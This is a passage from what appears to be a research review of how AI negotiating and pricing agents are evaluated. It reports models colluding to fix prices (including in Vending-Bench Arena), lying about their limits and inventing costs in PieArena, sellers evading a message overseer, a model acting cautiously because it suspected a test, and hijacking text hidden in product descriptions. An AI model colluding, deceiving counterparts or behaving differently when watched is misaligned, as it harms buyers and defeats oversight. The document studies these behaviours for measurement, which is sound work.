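In the second row, the agent's deal would look fully efficient, because its own figures show no gain from faster delivery. In the third, the agent records a profit on a purchase that leaves the buyer worse off. Neither mistake can appear in a simulation that scores the deal with the same figures it gave the agent.

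Real people also have preferences that a list of prices doesn't capture. One Project Deal agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The snowboard closely matched his taste, but he had no use for a second one. A benchmark that assigned the snowboard a fixed value of $80 would have counted this as a good purchase.

An advantage of invented preferences is that the designer knows them exactly, while a person's stated limit may be a guess, an opening position or wrong. Simulations are good for comparing how agents bargain toward a known goal, but we need tests with people to find out whether the agents are pursuing the right goal.

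Project Deal also did not measure any advantage a stronger model might have in asking good interview questions. Each participant had one interview, which supplied the instructions for all four markets. Researchers could measure this advantage by testing every combination of interviewing model and trading model.

### Will better models close the gap?

Weaker models may catch up as the best ones approach a limit, since no agent can win more than the available surplus. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) offers some support from the market for AI services. The researchers used card payments by 174 million consumers and found that Americans increasingly treat these services as close substitutes. Many subscribers switch when a major new model comes out, and nearly all pay $30 a month or less. If the services remain similar and cheap, few people need to use a much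 weaker agent.

In the same data, about 2.9% of US consumers paid for a major generative AI service as of April 2026, and the share was highest among younger people and those with higher incomes. Others may use free versions or a subscription from work, but they may not get the same agents. When Anthropic introduced the personal agent Claude Duet in October 2026, only paying subscribers could join the waiting list (CBS News, *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*, 2026).

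How the surplus is divided also depends on relative skill. A weak model that improves only as much as its opponent may get no better price. An employer or insurer can also afford to run a stronger model for longer than most of the people it deals with. Vaccaro told the Financial Times, according to Colliander, that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but that gaps in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to those with the most resources.

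Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 now have successors, so Project Deal's figures describe the gap between older models. Anthropic could rerun its two markets with each new pair of large and small models. A shrinking price difference would be good evidence that the weaker models were catching up in bargaining. The loss from agents knowing too little about what their users want might shrink more slowly, because it depends partly on how much time people spend explaining. Someone with clear priorities and an hour to explain them could still be better represented than someone using the same model in a hurry.

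### Equal agents or a warning label

A marketplace could remove the difference between models by giving everyone the same one, as Anthropic did in its two all-Opus markets. By the regression's estimates, prices between two Opus agents would be only about $0.23 higher than between two Haiku agents. A shared model would suit a platform that already sets the rules for both sides, such as a site for second-hand goods, but it would be hard to impose on a job offer or a commercial lease. It would also stop people from choosing an agent they trust, and it wouldn't help those whose agents had misunderstood them.

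*Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper from Google DeepMind, warns that agent markets could worsen inequality and considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among agents. An auction with simple rules leaves less room for persuasion than open haggling. Its fairness would still depend on how much each person had to spend and on whether the agents bid sensibly. Several models in the double auctions described earlier did not bid sensibly.

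Disclosure is a milder remedy, but its effect depends on who is told. Knowing that their own agent runs on a small model would help people decide whether to pay for a better one. The model's name would mean little to most of them, so a notice would have to state the likely loss, such as "sellers using this agent received about $2.70 less per item". Telling the other side is riskier, because an opponent that knows it faces a weak negotiator can demand more at the start and hold out longer. A rule intended to protect people with weaker agents could therefore make them easier to exploit.

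Regulators could also set a minimum standard. According to Colliander, Anthropic's report on Project Swap compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client and pass a licensing exam. Anthropic suggests that agents may need a similar certificate, along with a test of whether they have understood the client. A minimum standard would not narrow the gap between adequate and excellent agents, but it could keep the worst agents out of important negotiations.

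### What does an agent owe the other side?

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. Colliander writes, citing the newspaper's two unnamed sources, that the company wanted to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting a reasonable outcome. It had also considered asking users to sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, similar to a power of attorney. Other open questions included how often an agent should check with its principal and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic declined to comment to the newspaper.

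Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave. One aim is for Claude to be helpful both to the people it acts for and to society, but this is too general to determine how Claude should divide a surplus of 40 between a client and a stranger.

Lawyers' familiar argument for taking the client's side is that the other party can have a lawyer too, so each can push hard and the result should be tolerable. This argument is much weaker when one representative is far more capable than the other and the weaker side doesn't know it. An agent that presses a confused opponent into a bad price is then benefiting from the other side's poor representation, and some would say it should hold back.

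An agent that goes easy on weak opponents gives away its own principal's money. Going easy would also reward pretence, because a strong agent could act confused to get a better price. A more workable rule might let agents bargain hard within limits that apply to everyone, such as a ban on lying or a period in which a person can cancel the deal. A platform or legislator can set these limits in advance, so agents don't have to judge how much leniency each opponent deserves.

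Someone would still have to be accountable for the results, and Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether that should be the organisation that deploys the agent, the company that makes the model or the person who wrote the instructions. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, considers the harder case where many agents' deals combine to cause harm, and asks whether the injured person can reach anyone with the authority to put it right. If a tenant overpays because every landlord's agent is better than every tenant's, there may be no mistake in any single negotiation that a court or platform could correct.

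### Making unequal representation visible

A benchmark can hide this inequality by averaging over opponents or reporting only the joint surplus, but a few additional measurements can reveal it.

| What to report | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Each side's surplus for weak–weak, weak–strong, strong–weak and strong–strong pairings | How much a person loses by having the weaker agent, as buyer and as seller |
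| Total surplus as more agents get the stronger model | Whether the stronger model creates value or takes it from others |
| The loss in money, next to the cost of running each model | Whether paying for the better agent is worthwhile |
| Agreement between the agent's ranking and the person's own | How well the agent understands its principal |
| The same agreement without an interview, and when people repeat their rankings | How much the interview adds, and what level is achievable |
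| Losses from poor knowledge and from poor trading | Whether to improve the interview or the negotiator |
| People's preference between results, without knowing which model produced them | Whether they can detect a disadvantage |

The preference test needs far more people than Project Deal had. If 61% of people really prefer the stronger model's result, as 17 out of 28 would suggest, a study would need about 170 people who have experienced both models to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference. The study should also ask some participants to judge a single deal on its own, since that is how they would see an agent's work in an ordinary market.

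## Can these tests reveal collusion?

A buyer with a weak agent can still get a fair price if several sellers compete for the sale, but not if the sellers' agents collude. Suppose a test records two competing sellers with costs of 60 both asking for 95, as in the earlier example of collusion. There are three ways this could have happened:

- *Explicit agreement.* The sellers' agents promise each other, in messages, not to go below 95.
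- *Tacit coordination.* They promise nothing, but each stays at 95 because it expects the other to answer a price cut with a cut of its own.
- *Mere overpricing.* Each asks too much for reasons unrelated to the other. It may have copied a number from its instructions, or failed to notice that a lower price would earn more.

The price is 95 in all three cases, so we can't tell from it which one occurred. An agreement doesn't always produce a high price either. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* quotes a DeepSeek R1 seller that proposed a minimum price of 66 when the cost was 65. This was an open attempt to fix prices, but the seller would have earned only 1 per sale at that minimum.

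Researchers also disagree about what to call collusion. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use the word whenever learning algorithms produce outcomes above the competitive level without being designed to do so by a human. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use it only when sellers would punish a rival for cutting its price. Overpricing alone can count as collusion under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

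### Measuring the rise in profit

Most studies use an index that compares the sellers' profit with two benchmarks:

- index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If sellers would earn 100 under competition and 160 as a monopoly, and they earn 136 in a test, the index is (136 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.6. The sellers have gained 60% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. Researchers often calculate the index from prices instead.

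The price and profit versions of the index can disagree completely. When Tran and Yu had copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, set prices without any training, the price index was 13.1 but the profit index was −1.69. The sellers had set prices so high that they sold little and earned about an eighth of the competitive profit. A reader who saw only the price index might suspect an extreme cartel.

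### Two sellers, 300 periods and no messages

Fish and colleagues adapted a pricing game that economists had used in 2020 to study simpler learning algorithms. Two agents each sell a similar product that costs 1 to make, and they set their prices at the same time. If they charge *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of units that seller 1 sells is:

- *q*<sub>1</sub> = 100 × *a*<sub>1</sub> / (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + 1), where *a* = e<sup>(2 − *p*)/0.25</sup> for each seller

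The cheaper seller gets more customers, but not all of them. The 1 in the formula represents people who buy nothing. In the competitive equilibrium, both firms charge 1.47, sell about 47 units and earn 22.29. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 for each product, and each firm would sell about 37 units and earn 33.75.

The agents know their own cost but not the demand formula. In each of 300 periods, they see recent prices along with their own sales and profits, and they can leave notes for themselves but cannot send messages. Their instructions tell them to maximise long-run profit and don't mention cooperation or retaliation.

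The original experiments used GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. The first prompt included a repeated instruction not to undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that pricing below the competitor would typically sell more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both prompts. Profits were close to the monopoly level under the first but averaged 28.6 under the second, an index of 0.55.

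When asked, agents given the first prompt also answered, 20 times out of 20, that a lower price would sell more. The second prompt therefore added no new information, but its wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

A third prompt told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. In theory, this should weaken collusion, because the gain from undercutting a rival comes immediately and the punishment comes later, but average profit hardly changed, at 28.3. The agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as under the second prompt.

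GPT-4 is now several generations old. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using the prompt that had led to the highest prices. Over the last 50 periods of 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19. These averages correspond to a price index of 0.71 but a profit index of only 0.43.

The gap between the two suggests that the runs varied a lot. If both sellers had charged exactly 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. Tran and Yu found a similar spread in eight shorter sessions with the same model. Two sessions reached cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price, one had unequal prices, two settled at low prices, and in the other two prices were still falling when the sessions ended. Average profit was 1.14 times the competitive level, but the difference was not statistically significant.

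### Were the agents afraid of a price war?

Fish and colleagues split the GPT-4 agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Because an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, the researchers also tested whether such sentences affected prices.

The researchers returned each run to an early period, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and asked for a new price. Across 3,024 trials, the new prices were 0.039 higher on average, or about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which could account for part of the change but cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions.

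This is good evidence that planning to avoid a price war leads to higher prices, but weaker evidence that a price cut would have started one. To support the second claim, Fish and colleagues relied on a regression in which an agent tended to charge less after its rival had charged less. Tran and Yu found the same pattern with gpt-oss-20b when it was told to care only about the current period. Such an agent has no reason to punish a rival, so the pattern cannot establish that agents are punishing each other.

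Agents' written reasoning is unreliable evidence of collusion, because a regulator who read nothing else could miss high prices or see threats that no agent would carry out. In Tran and Yu's tests, open-weight models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, but another model kept prices above the competitive level even though its stated reasoning was the most faithful to how it set them.

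### Cutting a price to see what happens

A more direct test is to make one seller cut its price and watch the other. In the pricing game, each seller earns 33.75 a period when both charge the monopoly price of 1.92, or 67.5 over two periods. If one cuts its price to 1.73 for a single period, it earns 40.4 in that period. What it earns in the next period, after going back to 1.92, depends on its rival:

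- If the rival ignores the cut, the seller earns 33.75 again. Its two-period total is about 74.1, so the cut paid off.
- If the rival copies the cut one period late, the seller earns only 23.8. Its total is 64.2, so it would have done better not to cut.

Only the second rival gives the seller a reason to keep its price high. But both rivals charge 1.92 until someone cuts their price, so until then they look the same in the price records.

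Tran and Yu audit a market for signs that sellers punish price cuts. They copy the market mid-run, force one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compare the rival's next prices in the two versions. Both versions use the same random draws, so that the forced cut is as far as possible the only difference. The response is the rival's price cut divided by the forced cut. A response above zero is not enough to show punishment, because even a seller maximising only this period's profit would show a response of 0.29 to 0.44.

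The audit separated two groups of agents that otherwise looked alike. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train each copy of Qwen3-0.6B against one of two programs, then paired each trained agent with itself.

| Program the agent trained against | Price index | Profit index | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from cutting, in periods of competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
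| Undercuts unless punished | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Agents trained against the copying program had learned not to cut their prices, but they had not learned to respond when a competitor did. Any newcomer could have undercut them and profited. Agents trained against the undercutting program had learned to match cuts, so a 10% cut lost money. This enforcement was weak because cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and it appeared in only four of nine training runs.

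Of nine models that Tran and Yu tested setting prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals, with a response of 1.01. It acted to enforce high prices but usually failed to reach them, so the index and the audit can disagree in this direction too.

A negative result from the audit is informative only if the audit can detect punishment, so the researchers also tested agents they had instructed to punish, and the audit detected the punishment. It could still miss an agent that ignores a single price cut but would respond to several in a row. The audit also requires a market that researchers can copy, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible in a real market.

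### Habits that look like cooperation

Copies of one model often make the same choice without coordinating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Two sellers that run on one model might also choose the same high price without coordinating.

One way to detect habitual pricing is to change the currency so that every amount is ten times as large. A seller responding to its market should then charge ten times as much, and the index should stay the same. Tran and Yu tried this on seven setups with open-weight models, and the index changed in six. These agents seem to have anchored on familiar numbers.

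Numbers in the instructions can have a similar effect. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) ran the pricing game with GPT-6 Luna in five markets. In three of them, both sellers settled into a price range from halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices to 20% above the monopoly price. Prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly level. The researchers then replaced some of the agents in the three collusive markets and ran each market for ten more periods.

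| Agents in the market | Periods in which both prices stayed in the band |
|---|---|
| Both original | 30 of 30 |
| One replaced | 9 of 30 |
| Both replaced | 1 of 30 |

This looks like a cartel that depended on its members, but buyers would not have benefited from its breakup. The new agents opened near the price ceiling in their instructions, which was above the monopoly price. Collusion ended by the study's definition because prices rose.

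Researchers can also check whether the agents are able to compete. If they are, high prices are harder to blame on incompetence. Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitors. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, confirmed that their agents could find both the monopoly price and the competitive price to within 5%.

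### Mixing the sellers

If high prices come from habits that copies of a model share, those prices may disappear when the sellers differ. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers in markets based on DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to maximise profit over a long horizon, while "myopic" ones considered only the present.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
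| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with full market data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent and a simple learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One patient agent and the same algorithm, frozen after training | 2% |
| A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
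| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information cut the price rise by half or more, but a difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Three sellers had the highest percentage price rise, but that doesn't necessarily mean they colluded more successfully than two. An extra seller usually lowers the competitive price, so the same final price is a larger increase over it. An index that also used the monopoly price would make the comparison fairer.

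Mixing different kinds of sellers can disrupt real coordination as well as shared habits. Keppo and colleagues think the simple algorithm broke up the high prices because it could not interpret the language model's cooperative pricing. A fall in prices after mixing therefore doesn't prove that the original sellers only had the same habits. To find out, researchers would also need to force a price cut in the original market and see whether the other sellers responded.

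### When sellers can talk

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers send each other messages. Five sellers, each with a cost of $80 per lot, and five buyers, who each valued a lot at $100, traded for 30 rounds. Each agent could trade one lot per round, at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1, except in experiments that compared models.

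The researchers added two kinds of pressure. In the *oversight* condition, another agent read the sellers' messages and could restrict them to a few characters. In the *urgency* condition, the chief executive sent a message warning sellers that the company would decommission them if they did not keep healthy profit margins. The last column of the table is a rough estimate, total profit divided by the average profit per lot.

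| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers who could send messages asked for higher prices, and a language-model judge found more signs of coordination in their private reasoning. But the evidence that they sold at higher prices is weak, because there were ten sessions with messages and ten without, and the confidence intervals for the two average prices overlap. Sellers also earned less with messages, because they made far fewer trades. They seem to have agreed on asking prices that were higher than the buyers would pay.

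The competitive price in this market is also uncertain. Agrawal and colleagues set it at $90, the midpoint between cost and value. But with five identical sellers and five identical buyers, everyone who wants to trade can do so at any price from $80 to $100. Adding a sixth seller would provide a clear baseline, since competition among the sellers should then push the price towards $80.

Urgency raised prices much more than messages did, but the instructions may be part of the reason. The chief executive's message said that management was tracking the average price of each seller's completed trades. An agent judged on that measure should hold out for a high price even if it is the only seller in the market. The researchers could have separated this effect from collusion by applying the same pressure to sellers who could not communicate.

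Oversight alone lowered prices, though some sellers kept trying to signal to each other after the overseer had restricted their messages. When sellers also faced urgency, oversight barely changed the price.

The model may also matter. Sales averaged $91.44 when all five sellers ran on GPT-4.1, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $89.37 with a mixture, but the intervals for these averages overlap too.

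### Price floors among newer models

In August 2026, Anthropic reported similar experiments with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price. Agents given a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche.

Firms can harm buyers by dividing up a market, even if no one mentions a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms that could not communicate still came to specialise in different goods. A test that only compared sellers' prices for one product could miss this.

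Without the channel, Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list, which the company also calls collusion. This is less convincing, because competition should also lead sellers to charge the same price if they have the same costs and buyers see no difference between their goods. If the wholesale price is 10, matching at 10 would be a sign of competition, while matching at 15 would be a reason for suspicion. Anthropic does not report the prices, so its result could reflect either competition or collusion.

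Vending-Bench Arena, from Andon Labs, has produced the best-known price agreements between models. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, starting with $500. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, they know their rivals are AI systems but see only human pseudonyms.

In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), the others agreed and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports $11,182 for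 Opus 5, but that was its average when it played alone.

The emails are direct evidence of an explicit agreement, and shared habits are an unlikely explanation because the three models came from different companies. But the agreement did not hold, and it is not clear what the price would have been without it. Sol cut its price without being forced to, but the cut can be used like a forced deviation. The other agents' next prices would show whether they punished it, and repeating the contest from that point with Sol's price held at $2.15 would show how much of their response was due to the cut.

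Agents can also talk about cooperating without enforcing it. When Tran and Yu let traders based on Qwen3-8B send one message per period, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded when another deviated.

### How the studies compare

Five controls help separate collusion from incompetence and shared habits. Removing the message channel prevents sellers from making an explicit agreement. A known competitive price shows whether they are overcharging, and forcing a seller to cut its price shows whether others try to enforce a high one. Using models from different families makes shared habits less likely, and neutral instructions ensure that the designer has not asked the sellers to collude.

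| Study | No message channel | Known competitive price | Forced price cuts | Mixed model families | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, but changed agents' plans | No, only mixed prompts | Yes, though wording mattered |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Tested with and without | Uncertain | No | Yes, in one experiment | Not under urgency |
| Keppo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Mixed sizes and algorithms | Yes, with a stated time horizon |
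| Anthropic | Tested with and without | Not reported | No | No | Profit goal |
| Vending-Bench Arena | No | Not reported | No, but one agent cut its price unprompted | Yes | Profit goal |
| *Sticky Collusion* | Yes | Yes | No, but replaced agents | No | Yes |
| Tran and Yu | Yes, in the pricing game | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, except in checks of the audit |

No study has all five. The most useful addition would be to force price cuts in markets where the sellers run on models from different companies, since real competitors may well use different models.

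Neutral instructions are a weaker safeguard against collusion than they appear. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) automatically refined agents' prompts to increase profit. The resulting agents colluded more stably than those with the original prompt, including in markets with different demand. A company that tuned its pricing agent this way could end up with a collusive prompt without intending to. Benchmarks should therefore test tuned prompts as well as untuned ones.

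Keppo and colleagues question whether researchers need to know why prices are high, since buyers pay the same either way. They also point out that nobody can reliably read a model's reasons. These are good reasons to measure prices first, but the cause still matters to anyone who wants to lower prices. A new competitor could profitably undercut sellers that are only overpricing, but would lose money against sellers that punish cuts. Researchers can tell how agents would respond to a price cut by forcing one, without having to read the agents' reasons.

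### Are the agents only playing a game?

Models are trained on a lot of text about pricing games, and these experiments resemble textbook exercises. An agent might reasonably infer that it is in a simulation, that no real customer will pay the price, and that cooperating with the other player is a legitimate way to win. It might behave differently in a real shop.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, contains some evidence on this question. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to raise prices together with a rival because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks the model was more worried about consequences than ethics, and it sometimes considered what punishments the simulation might contain. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude, saying that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

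The example also shows that a test can look too reassuring when an agent suspects it is in a simulation. An agent that behaves well because it expects the simulation to punish collusion might collude in a real market where it sees little chance of being caught. An agent that colludes because it thinks it is playing a game could also mistake real work for a game, since a pricing agent there also sees little more than a cost, a table of past sales and an instruction to make money.

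Researchers can test how much the agents' interpretation of the market matters by running the same market with a note that real customers will pay these prices, with a note that price agreements are illegal, and with neither. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. If such a note brings prices down to the competitive level, a company could add it to its agents' instructions. If prices stay high, it is less likely that the agents set them because they believe the market is only a game.

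### What the law needs besides a high price

Competition law targets agreements between people, as Tran and Yu note, so it may not reach sellers that keep prices high without an agreement. The emails in Vending-Bench Arena could help to prove an agreement, but the pricing game leaves no such record. A forced price cut could show that an agent punishes its rivals, but not that the companies using the agents had agreed to anything.

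Investigators can also look at what information companies share. Keppo and colleagues cite the US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, which was about sharing information that could help competitors coordinate. In their own experiments, unequal access to data reduced the price rise from 22% to 7%, which offers some support for that approach.

A seller who wants to obey the law can't rely on asking the model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead them to collude, it said no. They also quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company needs to understand how its pricing technology works. A company could start by copying its agent into a simulated market, cutting a competitor's price and recording how the agent responds.

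## Can these tests reveal deception, manipulation and broken instructions?

Collusion requires several sellers, but a single agent can take money from its counterpart by bluffing, lying or applying pressure. It can also harm its own principal by ignoring a spending limit. In the running example, the buyer values the item at 100 and the seller's cost is 60. The table shows five kinds of conduct in that sale and how researchers could detect each one.

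| Conduct | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted bluff | The seller says it will never go below 90, but would accept 61 | Compare the agent's claims and offers with its hidden limit |
| False statement of fact | The seller says that a used item is new | Check each claim against the facts in the agent's instructions |
| Pressure | The seller begs, or demands an answer at once | Run the same negotiation with and without the pressure |
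| Hijacking | A product description contains text that imitates an order from the buyer's principal | Add the text to an ordinary description and see whether the buyer's choice changes |
| Exceeding the principal's limit | The buyer's agent pays 105, or the seller's agent accepts 55 | Check the final contract against the limit |

Deception, manipulation and broken instructions need separate measures because a check designed for one can miss the others. A program that compares the final price with each side's limit would not detect a lie about the item's condition. A judge looking for false statements would miss pressure that relies on true ones, such as a seller truthfully saying they need the money by Friday. Whether a bluff is acceptable also depends on the setting, since bluffing may be part of a card game but forbidden on a shopping platform.

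Outcome scores can reward bluffs, lies, pressure and hijacking. If one of these tactics raises the price from 80 to 95, the seller's surplus rises from 20 to 35 and the seller's agent looks more skilful. The joint surplus is still 40, so efficiency measures don't change. Most benchmarks also fix the item's value to the buyer in advance, so they overstate the buyer's gain when the seller lies about the item's condition.

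An agent that breaks its own limit lowers its principal's score, but a joint score may not show this either. At a price of 105, the buyer loses 5 and the seller gains 45, so the joint score is still 40. AgenticPay treats any deal that leaves one side below zero as invalid, which avoids this problem.

### Bluffing with worthless cards

*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) measures bluffing without interpreting messages. The benchmark adapts a card game in which four players collect sets of animals over 50 to 60 turns. Each player starts with seven money cards, two of which are worth nothing.

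Players can buy animals at auction or challenge another player who holds the same kind of animal. The challenger offers money cards face down. The opponent can accept them unseen and hand over the animal, or make a hidden counter-offer. If the opponent counters, the two sides exchange their money and the higher offer wins the animal. A bluff is an offer containing only worthless cards. It wins an animal for nothing if the opponent accepts, but any counter-offer above zero beats it.

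The researchers ran 242 games with seven inexpensive language models and three programs that follow fixed strategies. The table covers the 98 games they used for their main ranking.

| Agent | Skill rating | Offers that were bluffs | Offers accepted unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 8.8% | 36.3% |
| TrackerAgent (program) | 28.7 | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 7.0% | 32.1% |
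| SetRaceAgent (program) | 27.3 | 23.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 15.7% | 44.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 23.9 | 17.0% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 15.2% | 28.6% |
| EconomyAgent (program) | 22.1 | 30.6% | 14.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 15.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 25.7% | 51.1% |

The two best language models bluffed least, but TrackerAgent ranked between them while bluffing about three times as often. The timing of bluffs probably matters more than their frequency. Gemini 3 Flash bluffed when its opponents had run out of money and so could not make a winning counter-offer.

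Even this simple count can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes started a trade when it had no money left, so some of its "bluffs" were the only offers it could make. The count also leaves out an offer that hides one small coin among several worthless cards. Researchers could fix both problems by recording what each agent could have offered as well as what it did offer.

The rules include worthless cards so that players can bluff, and the agents were instructed to maximise their scores and couldn't chat. The results therefore show how agents use a permitted tactic, but they are poor evidence about whether the same models would lie to a customer.

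### Lies in business-school cases

Zhu and colleagues had a language model list each side's lies in transcripts from PieArena, their benchmark based on business-school cases. They gave the model both sides' private instructions to check the messages against. Lies include invented facts, false claims about an agent's own limits or alternatives, and false claims about the rules of the case. Vague remarks and arithmetic mistakes don't count. An agent's lie rate is the number of lies it told divided by the number of messages it sent.

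In one price negotiation, o4-mini played a homeowner and said its true maximum was $9,500, though its limit was $17,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the contractor and said its lowest price was $8,875, though it could accept $7,000. It also cited unusually high equipment costs that did not appear in its instructions. Many negotiators would treat the two claims about limits as ordinary bluffs but object to the invented costs. The lie rate counts all three claims equally, so it combines the first two kinds of conduct in the typology.

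PieArena also records whether agents correctly calculate what a deal is worth to them, produce their final answer in the required format, and refuse deals worse than their outside option. A second judge rates each agent's reputation. These are the results for nine of the 13 models, without additional software support:

| Model | Lies per 100 messages | Correct arithmetic | Valid format | Respected outside option | Reputation, from 0 to 1 |
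|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 94.6% | 98.8% | 100% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 0.644 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.9 | 5.4% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 80.0% | 61.9% | 100% | 0.618 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 83.0% | 68.3% | 100% | 0.632 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 99.6% | 98.6% | 100% | 0.641 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 22.6 | 44.8% | 78.1% | 95.0% | 0.566 |
| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.612 |
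| Grok 3 Mini | 5.8 | 80.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.564 |

A single figure for instruction compliance would be misleading. The two Claude models often broke the format rule, mostly by adding an explanation to an otherwise correct answer, but they never accepted a deal worse than their outside option. GPT-4.1 followed the format almost every time but accepted some deals that were bad for its principal.

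The lie counts may include mistakes, because the judge can check whether a claim matches the agent's instructions but can't tell whether the agent meant to deceive. In one job negotiation, Grok 4 said that a $144,000 salary was $21,000 below the middle of the market range, when the gap was about $6,000. The judge called this a lie, though the agent may have misread its instructions or made some other mistake.

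Errors by the judge matter most for models that seldom lie. Suppose 6% of an agent's messages contain a lie, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest messages. It would flag:

- 0.90 × 6% + 0.05 × 94% = 5.4% + 4.7% = 10.1% of messages

Nearly half of these flags would be false alarms. If 40% of messages contained a lie, the same judge would flag 39%, and only about one flag in 13 would be false. Grok 3 Mini's low score could therefore consist largely of false alarms, but Gemini 3 Pro's high score is harder to explain by false alarms. To estimate the judge's error rates, researchers should have people label a sample of messages from every model, including some the judge did not flag.

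The choice of case also affects which models look honest. o4-mini had the second-lowest lie rate of the 13 models in cases with several terms, at 6.4 per 100 messages, but the second-highest in the price-only case, at 46.8. *LLM Rationalis?* similarly found that o4-mini was the most likely of its models to invent an outside option. Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate instead fell from 47.9 with several terms to 24.0 on price alone, so a single lie rate doesn't describe a stable trait of either model.

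*Did lying help?* Agents that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a larger share of the surplus. Zhu and colleagues report a gain of 3.23 percentage points for each extra lie per message an agent told relative to its counterpart, but the usual difference between models is far smaller. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 differ by 0.286 lies per message, which corresponds to a gain of only 0.9 points. The analysis covers completed deals in cases with several terms, so it leaves out any losses from lies that caused a negotiation to fail. It also can't establish that the lies caused the gain.

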